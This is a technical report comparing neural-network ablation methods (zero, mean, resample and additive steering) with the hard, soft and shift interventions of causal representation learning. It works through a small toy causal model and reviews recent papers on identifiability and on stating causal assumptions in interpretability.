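# Zero, mean, resample and additive ablations compared with the interventions of causal representation learning

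## What is an ablation, and what are hard, soft and shift interventions?

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. One of their main tools is the ablation, in which they run the network, overwrite some internal quantity partway through, let the rest of the computation proceed, and look at how the output changes. Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning theory concerned with data generated by hidden variables. Theorists in this field study which experiments on those variables would make it possible to recover them. Their results are theorems, each of which holds only for data from a particular kind of experiment.

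Interpretability and causal representation learning both describe their methods as interventions, and both write them with the do(·) symbol from Judea Pearl's work on causality. But a batch of ablation runs may not be the interventional data that a theorem in causal representation learning requires. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that causal representation learning can specify which variables are recoverable from a network's internals, and under what assumptions. Whether a given ablation satisfies those assumptions depends on fairly fine details of how both fields define their terms.

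### Four ways to edit an activation

A neural network computes in layers. Starting from the input a_0, each layer l takes the previous layer's vector and produces a new one, a_l = F_l(a_(l−1)), and the last layer produces the output. An activation is the vector that a layer or component computes for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream, and each component adds its output to it.

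Write h(u) for an activation on input u, and h̃ for whatever a researcher puts in its place. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give formulas for the standard replacements, three of which matter most here:

- zero ablation: h̃ = 0
- mean ablation: h̃ = E[h(u)], the average activation over a dataset of inputs
- resample ablation: h̃ = h(u′), where u′ is another input drawn at random from the dataset

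The model then recomputes everything downstream of the edit, and the researcher compares the new output with the original. For instance, McGrath and colleagues tracked the score that a 7-billion-parameter language model gave to the word it had originally ranked first.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average, h(u) = μ + δ(u). Mean ablation removes only δ(u), the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes μ as well, so a drop in performance after it could come from the lost information or from the shift in the average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that a component has no particular reason to have its baseline at zero, so zero is not a neutral value in general.

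Mean ablation inserts the average activation once, while resample ablation inserts many different activations and averages their effects. Although the resampled values average out to the mean, the two methods usually give different results unless everything downstream is linear. Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues found substantial variance between replacements, and they averaged over replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

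The mean used in mean ablation depends on the dataset and on how one averages. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples and computes a separate mean for each position in the text. "Resample" has two meanings. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* reserves it for an independently drawn input, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also applies it to a replacement from a counterfactual input paired with the original prompt. The difference matters for causality because a paired input shares features with the original, whereas an independent one does not. From here on, resampling means an independent draw.

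An additive edit works differently from all three. It keeps the original activation and adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a number α:

h̃ = h(u) + αv

Researchers usually call this steering. They commonly build v as a difference of means, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as the average activation on prompts that express some concept minus the average on prompts that do not. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses a close variant that contrasts a prompt asking about the concept with 152 neutral words. The added vector is the same for every input, but its effect on the output can vary because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, later layers process the sum of the vector and the original activation.

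### Structural causal models and four ways to intervene

A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes, its parents, plus some noise of its own. In the notation of Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019), in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, lightly adapted, the rule for variable z_i is

z_i = g_i(parents of z_i, e_i)

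where the noise terms e_i are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which in the standard case has no loops.

The running example is a small model invented for this report, and the calculations on it are also the report's own. The variable z1 is normal with mean 3 and variance 1. The variable z2 is z1 + e, where e is a standard normal independent of z1, so z2 has mean 3 and variance 2. The graph has one arrow, from z1 to z2.

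An intervention changes the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules alone. Let p(z_i | parents) be the original distribution of z_i given its parents. The interventions that matter here are:

- constant hard, do(z_i = c): the rule becomes z_i = c, whatever the parents are
- stochastic hard, or perfect: p(z_i | parents) becomes q(z_i), a new distribution that ignores the parents
- soft, or imperfect: p(z_i | parents) becomes q(z_i | parents), a different distribution that still depends on them
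- shift: the rule becomes z_i = g_i(parents, e_i) + s, for some constant s

The density formulas for stochastic hard and soft interventions follow *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024). A constant hard intervention is the limiting case of a stochastic hard one in which q puts all its probability on a single point, and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines do(X = x) this way. Shift interventions are a special case of soft ones.

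Here is what each does to z2 in the example. None of them affects z1, since z1 is the cause and not the effect.

| Intervention on z2 | New rule | Mean of z2 | Variance of z2 | Covariance with z1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | z1 + e | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| constant hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stochastic hard | fresh draw, normal with mean 3 and variance 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| soft | 0.5·z1 + e | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
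| shift | z1 + e + 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In the stochastic hard row, the intervention leaves the distribution of z2 unchanged, so someone who recorded only z2 would not notice it. Its effect appears only in the relation between z2 and z1.

Intervening is also different from selecting cases. Among cases where z2 happens to equal 0, the average of z1 is 1.5, because a low z2 is evidence of a low z1. Under do(z2 = 0), the average of z1 stays at 3, because forcing z2 to a value gives no information about its cause, z1.

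Which kind of intervention is feasible depends on the variable. In a medical example from Ghassami and colleagues, an experimenter can often assign how much alcohol a person drinks, which is a hard intervention, but cannot remove the influence of all the causes of blood pressure and can only perturb one of them. In genetics, *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives a perfect gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

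Authors disagree about whether hard interventions count as soft. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, treat a hard intervention as a soft one whose new distribution puts all its probability on one value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a soft intervention as replacing a variable's rule with any function, including a constant, so hard interventions count as soft there too. But Ghassami and colleagues require the original causes to keep their influence under a soft intervention, and they deny that either notion is more general. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, define an imperfect intervention as one that is not perfect, so no intervention can be both.

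The distinction matters because a theorem about soft interventions automatically covers hard ones only under the inclusive definition. From here on, this report uses the exclusive definition, in which a soft intervention preserves some dependence on the parents.

*SCOUT* (2026) defines a shift intervention as a change in the mean of the noise, whereas the formula above adds a constant to the variable itself. The two definitions are equivalent in models like the example, where the noise is additive, but they differ if noise enters in another way. For instance, if z2 = z1·e, raising the noise e by s raises z2 by s·z1, which is not a constant.

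*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) treats certain interventions as functions applied to a variable's own value. A hard intervention is then a constant function, v ↦ c, and a shift is a translation, v ↦ v + s. Zero and mean ablation have the form of a hard intervention, at least on paper, and steering has the form of a shift.

### Hidden variables

So far the variables have been in plain view. In causal representation learning they are latent: nobody measures z. What one measures is

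x = f(z)

where f, the mixing function, is unknown too. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use the example of images of two balls. The latent variables are the balls' coordinates, x is the grid of pixels, and f is the process that renders one as the other. The theory needs f to be injective, meaning that different settings of z never yield the same x. Otherwise the data would not determine z even for someone who knew f perfectly.

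The data are divided into environments, each of which is one dataset gathered under one fixed intervention, or under none, in which case the data are observational. The mixing function stays the same across environments, and only the distribution of z changes. In the setting of Buchholz and colleagues, the analyst knows which dataset is observational but not which latent variable was intervened on in each of the others. The data are also unpaired, so no individual case appears both before and after an intervention. Each intervention in this setting is single-node, meaning it changes the rule of exactly one latent variable.

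To complete the running example, let the observation be a vector of three activations:

h = (h1, h2, h3) = (z1 + z2, z2, z1)

This f is injective because its last two outputs are z2 and z1. Every activation vector that arises naturally satisfies h1 = h2 + h3, so natural activations all lie on one plane in three-dimensional space.

Take an input with z1 = 4 and z2 = 5, so that h = (9, 5, 4), and edit only the first activation. Zero ablation gives (0, 5, 4). The mean of h1 is 6, so mean ablation gives (6, 5, 4). Resampling from an input with z1 = 2 and z2 = 3 gives (5, 5, 4), and adding 2 gives (11, 5, 4). None of the four results lies on the plane. Mean and resample ablation can also have different average effects on later layers. If the next layer squares h1, mean ablation always produces 36, while resample ablation produces 41 on average, because the average of h1 squared is the squared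 mean, 36, plus the variance of h1, which is 5.

### Why observation alone is not enough

The formula gives z1 as h3, but an analyst who has only a large sample of activations still has to recover z1. Many models would have produced the same sample, and the analyst has to consider all of them.

Liu and colleagues construct a rival for a model with precisely this structure. Let w1 = z1 and w2 = e. These two variables are independent, with no arrow between them, and the activations in terms of them are

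h = (2·w1 + w2, w1 + w2, w1)

The two models produce identical activations in every case. In one model, z1 causes z2. In the other, neither variable affects the other, and the mixing function reproduces the effect of that causal link. More observational data cannot distinguish the models, since both predict it equally well. Ahuja and colleagues describe the general problem using autoencoders, pairs of networks in which an encoder compresses the data into a code and a decoder reconstructs the data from the code. If any invertible map is applied to the code and undone at the start of the decoder, the reconstruction is as good as before.

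An intervention can distinguish the two models. Suppose a second environment comes from the stochastic hard intervention in the table, where z2 is a fresh draw. Then h2 and h3 are uncorrelated, and h3 varies as before. For the rival model to reproduce this, w2 would have to start cancelling w1, which requires the intervention to add an arrow from w1 to w2. The standard setups allow interventions to cut or alter existing arrows but not to add new ones, so the second environment rules out the rival model.

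### Grades of recovery

Latent variables are identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine them. There are degrees of identifiability, depending on how much a recovered vector ẑ can still differ from the true z.

At the lowest level, ẑ = b(z) for some invertible map b. ẑ keeps all the information in z, but no single coordinate of ẑ has to be interpretable. In the example, ẑ = (z1, z2 + z1²) would qualify.

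Recovery up to an affine map is better. It means that ẑ = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. This rules out nonlinear distortion but still allows any invertible linear mixing of the variables, so ẑ = (z1 + z2, z1 − z2 + 7) would count as recovering (z1, z2).

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) defines recovery in blocks by sorting the latent variables into groups and requiring each group of recovered coordinates to depend on just one true group. For the two balls, one pair of recovered numbers might mix only the first ball's coordinates, and another pair only the second ball's.

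The strongest grade is recovery up to permutation and scaling, where each recovered coordinate is one true variable multiplied by a nonzero constant. By this standard, (10·z2, −z1) is as good an answer as the true variables. Some theorems also leave an unknown constant added to each coordinate. Others allow any invertible function of each coordinate in place of scaling, so (z2³, z1) would count. This last variant keeps the variables separate but can distort each one nonlinearly, so it is neither stronger nor weaker than affine recovery.

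The term "affine identifiability" has different meanings in different papers. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), it means identifiability up to permutation, shift and scaling, which is close to the top grade. Ahuja and colleagues allow any invertible matrix A, which is the sense that applies here.

Without further information about z, a theorem of this kind can at best identify z up to permutation and scaling. If z2 were ten times larger and f divided it by ten before using it, every observation would be the same, and reordering the variables only changes their labels. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) notes that the ambiguity is greater when f is unrestricted, because f can undo any invertible function of a single coordinate.

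Experiments show the gap between the grades. Ahuja and colleagues generated data with polynomial mixing functions and trained autoencoders to reconstruct it. On observational data, a linear regression between learned and true latent variables gave an R² between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the setup, so affine recovery mostly worked. They tested for the top grade with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each learned coordinate with a true one and averages the correlations, with 100 as a perfect score. Autoencoders trained only for reconstruction scored about 60 to 80.

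Those scores don't show that the latent variables were nearly recovered, because a coordinate that mixes two variables can still correlate strongly with each. In the running example, the coordinate z1 + z2 has a correlation of 0.89 with z1 and 0.95 with z2.

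## What plays the part of the hidden variables when a network is ablated?

The theorems of causal representation learning concern interventions on latent variables z, when the analyst sees only the mixture x = f(z). In an ablation, the researcher overwrites activations. If the latent variables are concepts, then the activations are the mixture, and the ablation changes x rather than z. To apply a theorem to an ablation, one must first decide which quantities in the network are z, which are x, and which computation is f.

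We can map ablation onto causal representation learning in two natural ways. The observations x can be the activations of the edited layer, with the hidden variables z generating them. Or x can be the activations of a later layer, in which case the edited layer's activations are z and the part of the network between the two layers is the mixing function.

### Observing the edited layer

Joshi and colleagues have the edited-layer arrangement in mind when they propose applying causal representation learning to language models. They want to learn a map from a layer's activations to new coordinates with causal meaning.

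This requires f to be injective, so Buchholz and colleagues assume there are no more latent variables than observed dimensions. Language models may well violate this assumption. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its layers have dimensions, and then no continuous f can map every setting of the features to a different activation. If only a few features are active at once, an activation might still determine which ones. But Buchholz and colleagues assume z is Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable is practically never zero.

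The edit also has to correspond to some intervention on z, meaning that f could have produced the edited activations. The four edits of h1 in the running example fail this requirement because they move the activations off the plane of natural activations.

A further problem doesn't depend on the plane (this argument is the report's own). If T is the edit, the edited dataset consists of T(h) for natural activations h, so anyone who has those activations and knows T can produce it without running the network again. This also holds for resampling, because its random draws come from the same natural activations. The edited dataset therefore contains no information about z that the natural dataset lacks. In a gene knockout experiment, by contrast, the knockout changes the rest of the cell in ways the biologist could not have computed beforehand.

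The assumption that T changed exactly one latent variable could make the edited dataset useful in a theorem. It is a substantive claim about f and can rule out rival models. But the researcher supplies this assumption, and the edited activations don't support it.

The rival model from the running example, in which z1 and e are independent latent variables, matches the original model on every h. It therefore also gives the same result for every edit to h and for everything the network computes afterwards, so no set of ablations at this layer or later can show whether z1 causes z2.

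Changing the inputs avoids the problem, because the network then has to recompute h. Joshi and colleagues' main example, the sparse shift autoencoder, uses this approach. It learns from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts, and it provably recovers the varying concepts up to permutation and scaling. It needs no ablation, since the variation comes from the text. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them.

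### Observing a later layer

If the researcher edits h and records later activations y = g(h), where g is the part of the network in between, the setup has the structure that causal representation learning assumes. The researcher sets the hidden variables h and observes a mixture of them, and the mixing function g is the same in every environment because the network's weights are fixed.

But g must also be injective on both natural and edited activations, and networks often discard information. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so all negative inputs give the same output. If the next layer in the running example passed on only h1, then z = (4, 5) and z = (5, 4) would both produce 9.

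Ablation studies often record much less than a layer's activations. McGrath and colleagues, for instance, tracked the score of a single word, and any continuous function from two latent variables to one number must give some different pairs of values the same number. To use the theorems, a researcher would need to save a vector of later activations under each edit.

The hidden variables z must also include everything that reaches the observed layer. For example, a researcher might ablate one attention head, a transformer component that moves information between positions in the text. The residual stream carries other information past that head, so the head's output alone cannot serve as z.

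The three activations h1, h2 and h3 cannot be the latent variables in the theorems of Buchholz and colleagues, which assume that each latent variable has its own noise with positive variance. In the example, h1 is exactly h2 + h3, so it has no noise of its own. There would also be little to gain from recovering the activations, since the researcher can read them directly. If z1 and z2 remain the latent variables, the mixing function is f followed by g, and this composition has to be injective. But then the researcher is again editing a mixture of the latent variables, this time in the middle of the mixing function instead of at its end.

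### Components that carry several latent variables

The theorems of Buchholz and colleagues require single-node interventions, with at least one on every latent variable. Ablations usually target a neuron or an attention head, which need not correspond to latent variables. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers have long known of polysemantic neurons, which help represent several concepts, and conclude that single neurons are insufficient as units of analysis.

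In the running example, the activation h1 = z1 + z2 is polysemantic, while h3 is a copy of z1. Ablating h3 removes z1 from only one location in the layer, even though h3 looks like a better target than h1, because z1 still contributes to h1.

Raising z2 by 1 without changing z1 requires adding (1, 1, 0), which changes two activations. More generally, when f is linear, changing only one latent variable requires adding a multiple of that variable's column in the mixing matrix. But a researcher who knows the columns already knows f, which they were supposed to learn by applying the theorem.

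*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) relaxes the single-node requirement by proving an identifiability result for hard interventions that can hit several latent variables at once, provided the mixing is linear. The paper argues that linear mixing is less restrictive than it appears, since several other methods reduce nonlinear problems to linear ones. The result is probably the closest fit to a component that carries several variables. But the interventions still act on z before the mixing, and an edit to h1 alone corresponds to no setting of z.

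### Edits that do not propagate

Even if the researcher knows the right direction for z1, changing z1 in the layer differs from intervening on it in the setting of Buchholz and colleagues. An intervention in their setting affects the target's descendants but not its non-descendants. In the running example, z2 is a descendant of z1, so an intervention that raises z1 by 1 also raises z2 by 1 and moves h by (2, 1, 1). Raising z1 by 1 in the layer itself moves h by only (1, 0, 1).

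The variable z2 does not change because the network has already computed it before the edit. Each activation in a layer is a function of the previous layer, not of the other activations in that layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) builds this into its formalism, where an intervention on a layer recombines parts of representations computed before the intervention.

In the theorems' terms, the edit (1, 0, 1) is a two-node intervention. It raises z1 to z1′ = z1 + 1 and leaves the value of z2 unchanged, so z2 now equals z1′ + e − 1. The edit has therefore also shifted the rule for z2 down by 1.

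This is hard to notice from the activations. The edit changes (9, 5, 4) to (10, 5, 5), which lies on the plane and is what an input with z1 = 5 and z2 = 5 would produce. So an edit can have either problem, failing to propagate or leaving the plane, without the other.

The mismatch disappears when the edited variable has no effects within its own layer. For example, raising z2 by 1 moves h by (1, 1, 0) whether or not effects propagate. The mismatch also disappears when the edit comes early enough. If a network computes z1 in layer 5 and uses it to compute z2 in layer 8, an edit at layer 5 changes z2, provided layer 8 reads z1 from the place where the researcher changed it. But sometimes the causal link exists in the world and not in the network. For example, formal letters may tend to contain longer words, while the network computes formality and word length separately from the text. No edit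 inside the network would then reproduce the link, so the researcher would have to change the text.

To measure the two mismatches, suppose the next step of the network computes h1 + h3 and the input is the usual one, with z1 = 4 and z2 = 5, so e = 1.

| Change | h | h1 + h3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | (9, 5, 4) | 13 |
| zero ablation of h3 | (9, 5, 0) | 9 |
| z1 set to 0 in this layer, z2 kept | (5, 5, 0) | 5 |
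| do(z1 = 0), z2 recomputed | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The ablation lowers the output by 4, while the intervention on z1 lowers it by 12. Of the difference of 8, 4 comes from z1's contribution to h1 and 4 from z1's effect through z2.

### Which edits count as interventions?

A researcher could describe any of the last three rows as "setting z1 to zero". *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) studies this kind of ambiguity. It distinguishes actions in the world from interventions in a model, and points out that authors often leave the correspondence between the two implicit.

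Their opening dialogue involves two variables, A and B, that happen to have the same variances and covariance as z1 and z2. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change the distribution of A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too and asks him to try again. She accepts the experiment only once A keeps its old distribution. By that standard, her prediction would have come true even if B caused A.

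Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this generalises. If the model's own definition of an intervention determines which actions count as interventions, then every model that fits the observational data is also valid for interventions, and no experiment can refute it. They also show that several requirements on the correspondence, each appealing on its own, together imply this circularity.

An interpretability researcher can easily end up in Sofia's position. Someone who thinks that h3 is z1, and gets a surprising result from ablating it, can always conclude that the ablation also disturbed z2. The researcher can avoid this by deciding beforehand which edit counts as which intervention, based on the operation performed rather than its outcome. The operation is known in this case, because the researcher wrote the code that overwrites the activation.

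### Activations as the causal variables

Geiger and colleagues treat a trained network as a deterministic causal model. The activations are already the causal variables, the weights and activation functions are the rules, and researchers can measure and manipulate every variable exactly. Zeroing h3 is then a hard intervention on h3. No variables are hidden at this level, so the question of an injective mixing function doesn't arise.

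The remaining task is to find a simpler causal model that describes the network faithfully. Geiger and colleagues call this relation causal abstraction. It uses one map from states of the network to states of the simple model, and another from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. The abstraction is exact if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model with it.

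The simple model of an ablation study has three variables: the input X, the output Y, and a binary variable Z that records whether the researcher has ablated the component. X and Z both cause Y. When Z is 0, Y is the network's ordinary output. When Z is 1, Y is a degraded behaviour, specified in advance, for inputs where the researcher expects degradation, and the ordinary output for all other inputs. For instance, erasing the concept "dog" from an image captioner should spoil captions for images with dogs and leave other captions unchanged. The three-variable model is an exact description if the ablation degrades the output in the specified way on the expected inputs and changes nothing on the others.

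This standard is much less demanding than the theorems' standard, and an ablation can meet it. In the table, "ablating h3 changes the output from 13 to 9" is true of the network no matter what z1 is or where it goes next. But meeting this standard establishes less. Geiger and colleagues observe that the simple model has no variable for the concept and its possible values, so an ablation study can test whether a network uses a concept but not how it does so.

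A researcher can also convert the activations into new coordinates with an invertible map, set one coordinate, and convert back. In the coordinates (h3, h2, h1 − h2 − h3), the usual input is (4, 5, 0). Setting the first coordinate to 0 and converting back gives (5, 5, 0), the third row of the table. In the coordinates (h3, h2 − h3, h1 − h2 − h3), the same input is (4, 1, 0), and setting the first coordinate to 0 gives (1, 1, 0), the fourth row. Both maps are linear and invertible, and both have h3 as their first coordinate, but setting h3 to zero gives different results because the first system holds h2 fixed while the second holds h2 − h3 fixed.

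Choosing between these coordinate systems means choosing whether z2 or e is the second latent variable. Geiger and colleagues treat the usefulness of a decomposition as an empirical hypothesis. That seems right, but it does not settle the choice here, because both systems describe this layer and everything after it perfectly, so experiments on those layers cannot favour either. The question about z that causal representation learning tries to answer therefore remains open, though causal abstraction lets a researcher make true statements about the network without answering it.

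### Two calls to state the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 ask interpretability researchers to be explicit about this. Joshi and colleagues want each claim to specify the quantity it is about, the class of interventions that would measure that quantity, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. Since nobody has the true concept labels of a language model, they treat the latent variables z as reference points for stating which distinctions a given set of experiments can reveal. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, where a magnet reveals the difference but looking at them or weighing them does not.

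To test how well current papers match claims to evidence, one study annotated 186 claims from 50 papers using Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions as associational, interventional or counterfactual. Ablation provides interventional evidence, which supports a claim such as "ablating these heads lowers accuracy on these prompts", but the study classifies "these heads are necessary" as counterfactual. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported. Most of these were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit".

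This figure depends on how the claims were coded. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 produced the initial annotations, and seven models then classified the same claims with only moderate agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for the strength of the wording, where 1 is perfect). People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. The coding also took words at face value, so "encodes" counted as counterfactual even where an author meant "is decodable from". Reclassifying the gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing lowers the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers could interpret the language, not whether the findings are reliable.

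For single activations, the step from interventional to counterfactual is also smaller than the ladder implies, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the ablation. Counterfactual claims about latent variables are harder to test this way. In the table, the answer to "What would the output have been if z1 had been 0?" is 5 or 1, depending on what stays fixed, but the ablation gave 9. The pilot study compares only rungs, so it doesn't count mistakes of this kind.

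Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers that make causal claims to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress them, and discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They object that authors report a validation metric, such as the size of an ablation effect, as though it established the causal claim by itself.

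Some of the assumptions they list correspond closely to the mismatches above. For studies that combine probing with ablation, they name causal locality (the concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace) and intervention completeness (the ablation removes all of the concept's content). Ablating h3 in the running example violates intervention completeness, since h1 still carries z1. Their lists for patching and probing don't include any assumption about propagation within a layer. To present the ablation of h3 as an intervention on z1, a disclosure would have to add the assumption that z1 has no effects in the same layer, which is false here.

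Their audit is suggestive, but the evidence is limited. One coder examined ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed assumptions in part. Eight of the ten at least partly used a validation metric in place of an identification argument. Two coders then assessed another 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections. Between 19 and 26 of these papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved. But the two coders read only abstracts and basic metadata, which would hardly ever show whether a paper has such a section, so the zero out of 30 adds little. The evidence about full papers comes from the original ten. Lin and Liu say that they don't intend the audit as an estimate of prevalence, and their main argument doesn't depend on one.

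### Does a working edit need a guarantee?

A pragmatic objection to this is that if an edit does what its user wants, the user has no reason to care whether it acted on a single latent variable. Steering vectors can induce refusal and probes can predict sentiment without anyone first proving an identifiability theorem. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose judging interpretability by measurable success on well-chosen proxy tasks.

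Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the tested inputs may not carry over to others. They cite model edits that revert when someone paraphrases the prompt, steering vectors that become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that fail when the data change. With an identifiability result, researchers would know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if it breaks. They argue that success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the goal.

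The cited failures show that success in one setting is weak evidence about another, but not that identifiability theory would have predicted the failures. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs prospective validation. For now, a pragmatist could reasonably respond by testing on more varied inputs.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because different uses need different degrees of recovery. Joshi and colleagues suggest that binary classification needs only affine recovery, steering needs the right block of variables, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual variable. Lin and Liu make a similar concession to people who regard interpretability as engineering. Their disclosure rule applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, and other papers can describe their results without it.

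In the running example, ablating h3 lowers the output from 13 to 9, which is enough for someone who only wants a lower output. But using that result to report that z1 contributes 4 to the output would be a problem.

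## Which kind of intervention is each ablation?

Few real ablations edit z2 exactly, without disturbing z1 or leaving the plane of natural activations. Even one that did could be a hard intervention, a soft intervention or a shift, and a theorem about one of these may not apply to the others.

The kinds of intervention differ in what the new value depends on. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input, and partial if it can depend on the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, and adding Gaussian noise is partial. Causal representation learning needs finer distinctions, because a total ablation can insert either a constant or a random draw, and a partial one can keep all or only some of the old dependence. The classification below extends the paper's test to the definitions used here and is not a published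 result.

| Edit | New value depends on | Type of intervention | Dependence on causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zero ablation | nothing | constant hard | cut |
| mean ablation, one mean for all inputs | nothing | constant hard | cut |
| constant chosen to minimise the loss | nothing | constant hard | cut |
| projecting out a direction | nothing, for the coordinate along it | constant hard on that coordinate | cut for that coordinate |
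| resample ablation | a random draw unrelated to this input | stochastic hard | cut |
| mean per token position or prompt template | the position or template | soft | survives through position or template |
| resampling from matched inputs | the matched property and a random draw | soft | survives through the matched property |
| rescaling | the old value | soft | survives, multiplied by the scale |
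| adding a fixed vector | the old value plus a constant | shift | intact |
| adding random noise | the old value plus a random draw | soft, changing only the noise | intact, but noisier |

"Nothing" here means nothing that varies between runs. A mean depends on the dataset, but mean ablation uses the same value for every input.

An ablation is total if the new value doesn't depend on the input at all, while the last column covers only dependence on the edited variable's causes. A value that doesn't depend on the input can't depend on those causes, but the reverse isn't always true. Suppose an edit replaces z2 = z1 + e with 3 + e. The new value still depends on the input through e, so the ablation is partial. But it no longer depends on z1, so the intervention is stochastic hard. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* cites a concept-erasure method that changes activations as little as possible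 while making them uncorrelated with a concept. Using this method to erase z1 from z2 gives exactly 3 + e.

### The edits applied to z2

The next table shows the edits applied to z2 in the running example. Two of the edits use a property of the input, which here is whether z1 is above or below its mean of 3. The average of z2 is 3.80 when z1 is above 3 and 2.20 when z1 is below 3.

| Edit | New z2 | Mean | Variance | Correlation with z1 |
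| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | z1 + e | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| mean ablation | 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined |
| resample ablation | independent draw, normal with mean 3 and variance 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| mean by side of z1 | 3.80 or 2.20 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| resampling matched by side of z1 | draw from inputs on the same side | 3 | 2 | 0.45 |
| halving | z2/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
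| adding a constant a | z2 + a | 3 + a | 2 | 0.71 |
| adding noise of variance 2 | z2 + noise | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |

The correlation between z2 and z1 isn't enough to identify the type of intervention. Adding a constant to z2 leaves the correlation at 0.71, and so does halving z2, because halving shrinks z1's contribution and the noise e by the same factor. Replacing z2 with the mean for its side raises the correlation to 0.80, because averaging removes e. So an edit that most researchers would call an ablation can strengthen a variable's correlation with its cause.

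Two edits that both add to z2 can be different kinds of intervention. Steering by a fixed amount, such as adding 2 on every run, is a shift. Adding whatever amount brings z2 to a fixed target is a constant hard intervention. For example, adding 3 − z2 always gives 3, so it is equivalent to mean ablation.

Noise can be added in two places. In the table, it is added directly to z2. In McGrath and colleagues' formula for noise ablation, it is added to the network's input, and the researcher inserts the activation that the noisy input produces. The two versions agree in the running example, where z2 is z1 plus another term. But if the rule were z2 = z1² + e, noise n on z1 would add 2·z1·n + n² to z2. This would raise the mean of z2 and make its spread depend on z1, so the intervention would still be soft but would no longer change only the independent noise term.

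### Averaging activations or averaging effects

Mean ablation averages activations and resample ablation averages effects. When later layers are nonlinear, as in the earlier example of squaring h1, the two can disagree enough to reverse a study's conclusion.

Suppose the next step computes (z2 − z1)². On the usual input, with z1 = 4 and z2 = 5, the output is 1. Mean ablation sets z2 to 3, and the output is again 1. Under resampling, z2 varies around 3 with variance 2, so the output averages 1 + 2 = 3. The pattern holds across the dataset too, where the average output is 1 with no edit, 1 under mean ablation and 3 under resampling. Someone who looked only at averages would conclude from mean ablation that z2 makes no difference, and from resampling that losing it triples the output. (Mean ablation does change the output on most individual inputs. The changes just cancel.)

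The gap of 2 is again the variance of the edited variable. The gap disappears in the linear case, where *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that the mean is also the constant that minimises the squared error in the output.

Suppose the next step applies a threshold, computing max(0, z2 − 3), which is positive only when z2 is above its mean of 3. Mean ablation makes the output zero on every input. Resampling leaves the step active half the time with an average output of 0.56, as in the unedited network, but the inputs on which it is active are now random.

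Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which proposes a method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour, prefers resampling because it tests what researchers usually mean when they say that a component doesn't matter for a task. They mean that the component's output carries no relevant information about the particular input. They rarely mean that later layers ignore the output altogether, since replacing it with enormous numbers would usually break the network. Resampling keeps the usual distribution of activations but breaks their link to the input. In causal terms, it is a stochastic hard intervention whose new distribution is the variable's own overall distribution.

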